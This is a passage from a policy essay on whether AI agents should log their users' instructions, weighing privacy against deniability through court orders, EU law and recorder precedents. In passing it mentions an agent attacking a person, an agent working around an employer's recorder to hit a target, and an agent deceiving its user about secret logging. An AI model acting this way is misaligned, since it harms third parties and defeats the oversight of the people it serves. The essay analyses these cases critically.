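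Destroying the key probably satisfies the purpose of erasure if no copy of the key or the text survives and the remaining details identify nobody. These conditions are hard to meet. A recorder that derives its keys from one master secret can recompute a destroyed key while the master secret exists, so the lender would need an independent key for each debtor. For the woman leaving her partner, an entry labelled "train booking, Tuesday, 21:14" reveals too much even if its contents are unreadable.

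### The order to keep deleted chats

A promise to delete chats also has limits, as ChatGPT users found in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on Times articles and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. In January 2025, the Times and other news organisations asked the court to make OpenAI keep all user conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

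The news organisations asked again on 12 May, and the next day Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to stop deleting its output logs and to store separately any it would otherwise have deleted from then on. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. She noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve such data without an order.

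OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and developers using OpenAI's models on ordinary terms. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or developers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no stored data to preserve. The lawyer Jay Edelson, quoted by Dataconomy, said that sparing Enterprise customers had "no logic" and protected powerful businesses while exposing ordinary people.

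Two users asked to intervene. Wang rejected the first request because the user had filed it on behalf of his company without a lawyer. The second user, Aidan Hunt, said he had sent ChatGPT highly sensitive information and called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program", according to Slashdot. Wang rejected his request too.

The news organisations theorised that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall would delete their chats to hide it. On 3 June OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the order. It argued that nobody had produced evidence of such behaviour, that it already kept tens of billions of chats which the other side could sample, and that its opponents had implicitly admitted that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant. That percentage means many chats could still be relevant, since 0.006% of a billion is 60,000. OpenAI had a better argument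 about developers' data. It deleted that data on a 30-day schedule whatever the content, so nobody could have been choosing which records to delete.

Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Some may have had that reason, but the order covered everyone who deleted a chat on those versions, including people who wanted to hide a shelter's address.

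OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the judge approved in October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to hold the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to website domains the news organisations had named. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored chats, and that it was not giving the chats to the Times.

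In a separate dispute in the same case, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, by OpenAI's account. Wang ordered the company to produce 20 million, which OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) described as among the largest transfers of private personal information that any federal district court had ordered. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He also upheld her refusal to let OpenAI search for the relevant chats and hand over only those, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI complied after removing or masking identifying details, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

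OpenAI had its own reasons to resist, since the chats might help its opponents. In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). The company may have defended its users' privacy both sincerely and out of self-interest, and the users could not tell the two motives apart.

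Ramsden cautions that the preservation order does not mean everyone must keep every AI interaction. The order's practical lesson for users is that zero data retention is safer than a promise to delete. This applies equally to a private person and to a manager who wants deniability.

### Calls for an "AI privilege"

During the dispute, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for something like an "AI privilege", arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. People ask chatbots the questions they would ask those professionals, and some can't afford one. They may not ask if they fear that a court will read the answer.

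American law currently gives users' chats with AI little protection, and a judge let prosecutors use Heppner's chats with Claude. An AI privilege would differ from the privileges for lawyers and doctors, who owe duties to their clients and can lose their licences, which chatbots don't have. Lawyers' privilege doesn't cover clients who seek help with a crime or fraud, and an AI privilege would need the same exception. OpenAI was not a neutral advocate for an AI privilege, since it might have helped the company withhold the 20 million chats from the Times.

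The proposal is harder to apply to agents. A privilege for advice could cover a manager who asks whether threatening debtors is legal. It should not cover the instruction that leads an agent to threaten them, just as legal privilege does not cover a letter that a lawyer sends to the other side. Someone would have to separate the request for advice from the instruction, and both may appear in the same sentence of the log. A privilege also prevents only compelled disclosure, so the abusive partner with the password could still read everything.

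### Safeguards and what they cost

A log can protect privacy better than the examples above suggest, but each protection removes some evidence.

The simplest way to protect privacy is to record the agent's actions and leave out the conversation. The lender would keep the 400 emails and the manager's approval, but not the clerk's question about her back. It would also lose the manager's instruction, which is the evidence against "I never told it to". The lender could preserve some of that evidence by storing a hash of each instruction, with a random number added, and leaving the text with the user. The manager could later produce the text and prove it genuine, or could falsely claim to have lost it, in which case a court would have to decide what to infer from its absence.

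Deleting logs quickly limits what a thief or a future government can find. But if a log is deleted after 30 days, a debtor who finds a lawyer in the third month can't get it. The lender could suspend deletion as soon as anyone complains, but this wouldn't help people who discover the harm late or never learn that an agent was involved.

Splitting the key means that no single custodian can read the log. In one method, the key is a number, say 7, and the software picks a random slope, say 3, to draw the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives the lender the point (1, 10), a consumer group (2, 13) and an auditor (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7, while one point alone fits every possible key. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a different arithmetic.)

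If each custodian has an independent 10% chance of losing its share, a log that needs both of two shares becomes unreadable 19% of the time. If any two of three shares are enough, the figure falls to 2.8%, but three pairs of custodians could then secretly open the log together, instead of one. Splitting the key also slows ordinary work. The lender can no longer check its own log for threats every morning, so it may discover one only after a debtor sues.

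Opening the log only by court order keeps out employers and curious administrators, but also debtors who can't afford to sue. It would have helped Shambaugh little at first, because he didn't know whom to name in a suit. A judge may also order more disclosure than a user expects, as happened with the 20 million chats.

Finally, the log's keeper can tell users that a log exists, which lets them decide what to tell the agent, and notify them before anyone opens it, which lets them object. However, a guilty user who knows about the log may move the conversation to a phone, and one who learns of a request to open it may destroy other evidence. A court can delay notice of the request in such cases. Neither notice reaches third parties such as the journalist's source, who would need a warning more than the journalist would.

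### Telling privacy from deniability

Combining these safeguards suggests a test of whether the person would still object to a sealed record that could be opened only in a dispute over harm to someone else.

The sealed record differs from a log that only the customer can read, because the injured person can get it opened. People who fear snooping employers, advertisers or thieves should find it much more acceptable than an ordinary log, but someone who wants to disown an order should like it no better, since it opens in the case they are worried about. The lender's manager can't easily say that the debtors' privacy requires hiding who set the target.

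Even so, a sincere person might refuse for several reasons:

| Person | Why they might still object | What might satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Woman leaving her partner | He could claim in a custody case that she harmed the children, and get the record opened | A record without locations, and a judge who hears her first |
| Journalist | A government could call the leak a harm and identify the source | A record of the journalist's own instructions that omits contacts |
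| Insurance clerk | Her employer chooses the custodian and pays it | A custodian that the staff also choose |
| Lender's manager, if innocent | A court may read "Lift recovery to 60%" as an invitation to bluff | A record that also keeps the messages explaining the target |

Some people may refuse a log simply because they distrust whoever holds the keys. A custodian can be broken into or sold, or a government can change what counts as harm. The company behind ChatGPT promised users deletion within 30 days and fought to keep that promise, but a court set it aside for more than four months. Anyone who expects the seal to fail should judge the log by what it contains, whatever the rules for opening it. Others may object because they think less freely when a machine is recording them, even if nobody ever reads the log.

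An objection is weak evidence of bad intent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 people want deniability. If 90% of those 100 and 20% of the other 900 object to the sealed record, then 90 objectors want deniability and 180 don't, so two-thirds of the objectors are sincere.

Asking objectors what change would make the record acceptable separates the two groups better than the first question does. Suppose each objector may help choose the key-holders and leave out anything unrelated to the harm, as long as the record still shows who gave the instruction. If 72 of the 90 who want deniability and 18 of the 180 who want privacy still refuse, four in five of the remaining objectors want deniability. The 18 would include people with excellent reasons, such as a dissident who trusts no available key-holder because the police can compel all of them.

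## Should an agent keep a log against its user's wishes?

The dissident who trusts no one with the key and the manager who wants no trace of the 60% target may both tell an agent to keep no record. The agent gives the manager deniability if it always obeys, but may expose the dissident if it never does. Legislators in several trades have already required records over people's objections, often after a dispute about who could use the records.

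### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists some of these, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice major modifications and monitor the system in use.

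Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period.

A deployer of a high-risk system therefore can't drop the log just because a manager dislikes it. But the lender's agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and doesn't list debt collection. The agent would probably be high-risk if it also decided which debtors could borrow again. Someone who runs an assistant at home has no duty under Article 26, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

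Even a log that satisfies the EU AI Act may not show who decided what. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, so the choice depends on the system's purpose and risks. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Logs for these systems must include the names of the people who checked the result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for other systems, typical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss failures of delegation and oversight.

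Article 12 also does not mention tamper evidence, so a file that an administrator can edit seems to meet its wording. A technical standard could require more. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted one, the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which was still out for comment in May 2026. The German engineering association VDE's list of the draft's topics includes how to implement logging and how to choose which events to log, but not protection against tampering.

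None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

American securities law is stricter. Brokers must keep their business communications for three years, and for decades the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted electronic copies only on storage that nobody could overwrite. Brokers complained that this was costly and outdated. Since 2023 they have been able to use an audit trail instead, provided it preserves the original and shows who changed or deleted what, and when. So one regulator already requires something like a tamper-evident log, though nobody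 outside the firm has to hold a hash.

In the United States, Regulation F requires debt collectors to keep evidence of whether they complied with the law until three years after their last attempt to collect a debt. It applies mainly to firms that collect debts owed to others, so it usually doesn't cover a lender collecting from its own customers. Under the official commentary, collectors need not create records they would not otherwise have made, so a collector whose agent never stored the instruction "Lift recovery to 60%" would probably not break the rule.

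### What drivers and pilots got in return

A tachograph records a truck's speed, distance and driving time. The European Community made the device compulsory in the 1970s, and British drivers called it "the spy in the cab". Britain left it voluntary and told the European Court of Justice that compulsion might lead to strikes, but the court ruled against Britain in 1979. EU law now lets the authorities use drivers' personal data only to enforce road transport rules, such as the limits on driving hours.

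American truckers fought a similar device in court. In 2011 the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association persuaded a federal appeals court to strike down a rule on electronic logging because the regulator had not addressed the risk that employers would use the devices to harass drivers. The replacement rule, which took effect in December 2017, prohibits such harassment and makes location data less precise when a driver uses the truck privately. The association challenged that rule too, but lost.

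Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) found in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* that drivers then broke the limits on working hours less often, but the number of crashes did not fall. Drivers for small companies also committed more unsafe-driving offences, such as speeding, apparently to make up for lost time. An agent log could have the same effect. If the lender's log flagged only threats of legal action, a manager under pressure to reach 60% might switch to hinting that the lender will call the debtor's employer.

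Pilots resisted cockpit voice recorders. When the Australian scientist David Warren developed one in the 1950s, his country's pilots' federation reportedly said no plane would take off with Big Brother listening. Pilots later won strong limits on the recordings. American accident investigators may publish relevant parts of a transcript but not the audio, and the aviation regulator may not use a recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence. In a lawsuit, a judge must listen privately before releasing any audio and decide whether the party requesting it needs more than the transcript.

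The recorders also kept only the last 30 minutes at first, and later two hours. This protected pilots' conversations, but it also meant evidence could be lost. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, nobody stopped the recorder in time and it recorded over the emergency. Congress voted that year to require 25 hours. It is hard to tell how much safer the recorders have made flying, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

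Cars have recorders that save a few seconds of data around a crash. Since July 2024 all new cars sold in the EU must have one, and its data must be anonymous and protected against manipulation, which is more than Article 12 requires of a high-risk AI system. American law does not require the device. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to read it. Wouters and Bos (2000) studied recorders in seven commercial fleets and estimated that accidents fell by about 20% on average, with results varying between fleets. The drivers knew about the devices and their employers could check them, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of a recorder that nobody reads.

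People accepted these devices partly because they record so little. Data on speed and braking reveals much less than an agent's log, which might contain a resignation letter that its user never sent. Cockpit recorders do capture conversation, and their recordings have some of the tightest limits on use.

### To whom an agent must account

Human agents already have a duty to keep accounts, but it is too narrow to settle the matter. Section 8.12 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires an agent to keep and render accounts of money or other property that it receives or pays out for the principal. The agent owes these accounts to the principal, not to the people the agent deals with, and the duty is "subject to any agreement with the principal", so the principal can waive it. The duty also covers only money and property, and the lender's agent only sent emails.

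Section 8.12 therefore can't justify keeping a log against the principal's wishes, even if courts came to treat software as an agent. It does support keeping one against the wishes of a user who isn't the principal. The lender is entitled to know what its agent did and on whose instruction, and the manager can't waive that right unless the lender authorizes it. An agent that ignores the manager's request to stop logging may be obeying its principal, so the difficult cases are those in which the principal objects too.

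### Five answers

The lender's manager is one user to consider. Another is the woman leaving an abusive partner, whose assistant finds a shelter and books a train. A third is a plumber with two employees, whose agent sends quotes, orders parts and reminds customers to pay.

One answer is to let the user decide, as with a diary. EU law comes close to this for private people, since the AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply to them. That rule suits the woman, who risks far more from a log than anyone else risks from its absence. At the lender, it would give the manager control of the evidence against them. Giving the choice to the principal, in this case the lender, would solve that problem, but the lender might also prefer to have no log, and the debtors would be harmed.

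Another answer is that every agent should keep a log. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill, would require the consumer-facing agents it covers to do so, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Those agents would also need documented, limited and revocable authorisation from their users. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, backed by Bengio and more than 100 other contributors, includes auditability among its ten principles for managing agents. It presents the principles as good practice, not law, and acknowledges that some have much more mature evidence behind them than others.

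The best argument for universal logging is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which agents will do harm. MJ Rathbun belonged to a private person and wrote code for a drawing library, which seemed like a low-stakes use before the agent attacked Shambaugh. But a rule broad enough to cover MJ Rathbun would also cover the woman's assistant. She would be safe only if the law let her keep her requests and movements out of the log, and MJ Rathbun's owner could have used a similar exemption.

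A more moderate answer is that duties should rise with the stakes and match those of a human in the same job. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI tabled its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, on 24 November 2026, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Recommendation 22 gives this view some support. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) summarises it as saying that the law must be able to hold people or companies accountable when agents carry out tasks they would otherwise be responsible for themselves. This principle concerns liability and doesn't specify what anyone must record.

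Neely, who writes about technology and accountability, argues that an agent needs proper records when it spends money, commits the business or advises a customer, and that a chat log is enough for anything else. Under this rule, the plumber's agent would need proper records for ordering a boiler but not for arranging a visit. An empty threat to sue may not commit the business to anything, so the lender's 400 emails might not need them. A task can also start to need proper records halfway through, as the Davos errand did. An agent that starts keeping them only at that point will have lost the instruction that led to it.

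Holding an agent to the same standard as a human collector creates another difficulty. Few laws require the human to write down that the boss said "60% this month", so the agent need not store the target either. But a debtor's lawyer can question the human about what the boss said. An agent with no log can't give reliable testimony, and as Neely points out, its explanation after the event is weak evidence in a dispute. If debtors are to be no worse off than with a human collector, the agent has to record instructions that a person could have remembered.

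Some people would keep a sealed record that only a court can open. Cockpit recorders come fairly close to this, as does the A-corp proposal of Arbel and colleagues, which would normally hide an agent's owner from the other party. Sealing would protect the insurance clerk from her employer and the plumber's customers from casual snooping. The earlier objections still hold, since debtors may be unable to afford a court order and the woman's partner might obtain one. Disputes over agents could also be common, unlike plane crashes, and the people asking to open the log would often be the user's opponents, whereas crash investigators are not in a dispute with the pilots.

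The last answer is to impose no duty to keep a log but to presume the worst of anyone who lacks one. Srinivasan's proposed presumption against the developer of a coordinating agent works this way. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, has a milder version. If a manufacturer doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the order covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a manufacturer that never created a log may escape the presumption. The directive also doesn't help people whose only loss is financial, which may be true of the debtors.

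In the payoff model used earlier, *q* was the chance that a missing log makes a principal lose a case it would otherwise have won. If a presumption raised *q* from 0 to 0.9, a guilty principal would gain $35,000 a year from having no log, down from $350,000. But an innocent principal without a log would lose $465,000 a year instead of $150,000. That loss is tolerable if the principal could easily have kept a log, and harsh if it never knew that the software it bought had logging switched off.

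The table shows where each answer leaves the three users.

| Answer | The lender | The woman's assistant | The plumber |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user decides | The manager can switch the log off | She keeps no log | A wronged customer has only the emails |
| Every agent logs | The target and the threats are both on record | The shelter's address is on record unless the law exempts it | Affordable if the provider supplies the log |
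| Duties rise with the stakes | Depends on whether the law treats debt collection as high-stakes | No log of searches | A log of orders and payments, but not of appointments |
| Sealed record | Debtors need a court order | Her partner may persuade a judge to open it | Someone has to pay an outside key-holder |
| Presumption against whoever lacks a log | The lender has reason to overrule the manager | She has to explain why she kept nothing | Harsh if the plumber never touched the settings |

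For organisations of the lender's size, a logging duty that rises with the stakes seems best, as long as it covers the instruction. A presumption could enforce this duty by putting pressure on the lender, which can control the settings, instead of relying on the manager's conscience. For the plumber, most of the burden should fall on the provider, as it does under Article 12, which requires the system to come with logging built in. A presumption against the plumber makes sense only if the plumber switched that logging off.

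The woman should be able to refuse a log altogether. Some victims of private users would then have poor evidence, as Shambaugh did. That is a real loss, but private people have always been free to act without writing things down, and the alternative is a record of nearly everything that anyone with an assistant does. The case for this freedom would weaken if private agents began to cause harm on a scale that individuals rarely could before.

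### Recording, refusing and reporting

An agent can keep a log without reporting its user. The log may go unread for years, whereas an agent that reports its user has to decide that the user did wrong, choose whom to tell and act without hearing the other side. People could oppose logs they would otherwise accept if they fear being reported, so a logging rule should make clear that the agent will not send the log to anybody on its own initiative.

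Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, in practice protects people's oversight of the AI, not strangers' oversight of the user. It tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI or hide from legitimate monitoring. But for now it asks Claude to rule out reporting human wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, partly because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough. Under the constitution, Claude has a reason to refuse if the lender has set up a recorder and the manager tells Claude to work around it. Claude has little reason to insist on a log if the lender itself decides not to keep one, and the constitution also asks Claude to care about privacy and undue surveillance.

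*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code for its own models similarly ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That would stop an agent from bypassing the lender's recorder to reach 60%. But a lender that orders the recorder off is also exercising human control. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

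An agent can also refuse the work. In an article summarised in The Regulatory Review, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors want developers to build agents for high-stakes settings that refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve their principals. They would place legal duties directly on the agents without necessarily making them legal persons. Such an agent would refuse to delete its log after a debtor's lawyer had written to the lender, because deleting it would be spoliation. If there were no dispute yet and no law required a log, the agent would have no legal reason to object to the manager's settings.

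Such an agent might still make deniability harder. Whether a threat to sue is unlawful may depend on whether the lender plans to sue, which the agent can't tell from the accounts database. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect agents to seek help in difficult cases, so the agent would have to ask the manager about the lender's plans. If somebody kept a record of the manager's answer, it would settle much of the argument about what the manager knew.

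Secret logging is much harder to defend. The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. EU investment firms must also warn clients that they record calls about orders. A hidden log can't deter people who don't know about it. It does catch guilty people who would have used the phone instead if they had known, and courts authorise secret wiretaps of particular suspects for the same reason. Without such authorisation, an agent that told its user it was keeping no record while keeping one would be deceiving the person it works for. A provider that insists on a log can have the agent say so and decline the job if the user objects.

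### Users who go elsewhere

Strict logging rules may push the worst users to agents that keep no logs. A user can run an open-weight model with a program like OpenClaw and delete the logs. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a user who leaves a logged service would have a model at most about a year behind. Google employees only had to switch apps when they moved their chats to WhatsApp.

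Whether a rule still helps depends on how much harm is caused by the users who leave because of it, not on how many leave. Suppose investigators can trace all the harm done by users who stay and none of the harm done by those who leave. The rule then increases the traceable share of harm only if the users who leave cause less than the share that was untraceable before. If investigators could trace 40% of the harm before the rule and the users who leave cause 20% of it, the traceable share doubles to 80%. If they cause 70%, the traceable share falls to 30%, and the rule burdens the remaining users with no benefit.

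This objection is strongest for fraudsters working alone. The lender has an office, staff, auditors and a licence to protect, so it can't easily move its collections to an anonymous program on somebody's laptop. The manager could try using a private agent, but it would need access to the overdue accounts and the lender's email system, which the lender can refuse. Securities regulators have faced the same kind of evasion. EU rules require investment firms to take reasonable steps to stop staff from making client calls on private phones that the firm can't record.

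Many people also leave an official system because it is slow or intrusive. If the insurer logs the insurance clerk's pauses, she has a reason to use her own assistant, and the insurer then loses the record of her work too. A log limited to instructions, approvals and actions that affect other people would drive fewer of them away. Banning unlogged agents for everyone would do the most damage here, because it would criminalize the dissident as well as the fraudster.

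### What counterparties can check

An agent on a private computer still needs a bank or a card network to pay someone, and a shop to buy something. These businesses can refuse an agent that carries no proof of who authorised it, and they can keep copies of that proof. If investigators could use such copies to trace half of the harm done by leavers in the example above, the traceable share with *m* at 70% would rise from 30% to 65%, and the rule would be worth having again.

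In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) work out a version of this for online platforms, asking who should decide whether an account holder may use an agent to do what she may already do by hand. If the platform decides, it can wait until users and agent companies have spent money adapting to it, then block them or demand a share of the gains. Users and agent companies expect this, so they invest too little. If the user decides, her agent's provider does not bear all the costs that the agent imposes on the platform and other people, so it spends too little on safety.

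The proposed compromise protects access for agents that meet a verifiable standard. An agent must have the user's explicit and revocable authorisation, be auditable, respect limits on how fast it sends requests and use no more data than necessary. The platform can't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it can refuse an uncertified one. In the paper's simulations, this loses less value than giving either side full control, but the numbers were chosen to illustrate the mechanism, not estimated from real disputes.

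Applied to logs, this makes keeping a record a condition of access. The dissident could still run an unlogged agent for reading and drafting, and would need an auditable one only where a platform requires it. The scheme depends on who writes the standard. Zhang and Xu note that a platform can use the same technical restriction to protect security or to shut out rivals, and a shop that sells its own assistant has an obvious incentive to declare other companies' agents hard to audit. A platform could also demand far more of the log than it needs. For a purchase, it should be enough to see that a person authorised it up to a given amount, without seeing the conversation that led to it.

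*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) would go further and tie each agent to an identified legal person in an independent register. Organisations would then admit only registered agents, and governments could make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. One limit the paper lists is participants who remain outside the framework. Agents can also pass for people, and a bank that checks only those that identify themselves as agents will miss the ones that do. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, complaining that Perplexity's shopping agent presented itself as an ordinary web browser.

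Limits on what an agent can do are sometimes more useful than records of what it did. A 500-franc limit would have helped the man in Davos more than even an excellent record of how his agent spent 24,000 francs. Neely describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow, in which an agent could give refunds of less than $25. An $18 refund went through, and a control outside the model stopped one for $40. A bank could set similar limits on any customer's agent, whether or not the customer keeps a log.

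Banks and shops can't do much about emails like the 400 threats. But a law could require every collection message from an agent to include a 32-byte hash of the log entry behind it. The entry would contain the instruction the agent was following, with a random number added before hashing. If the lender later rewrote an entry, it would no longer match the hash in the debtor's inbox. A debtor who received a message without a hash would know, before any lawsuit, that the lender had not kept the required record.
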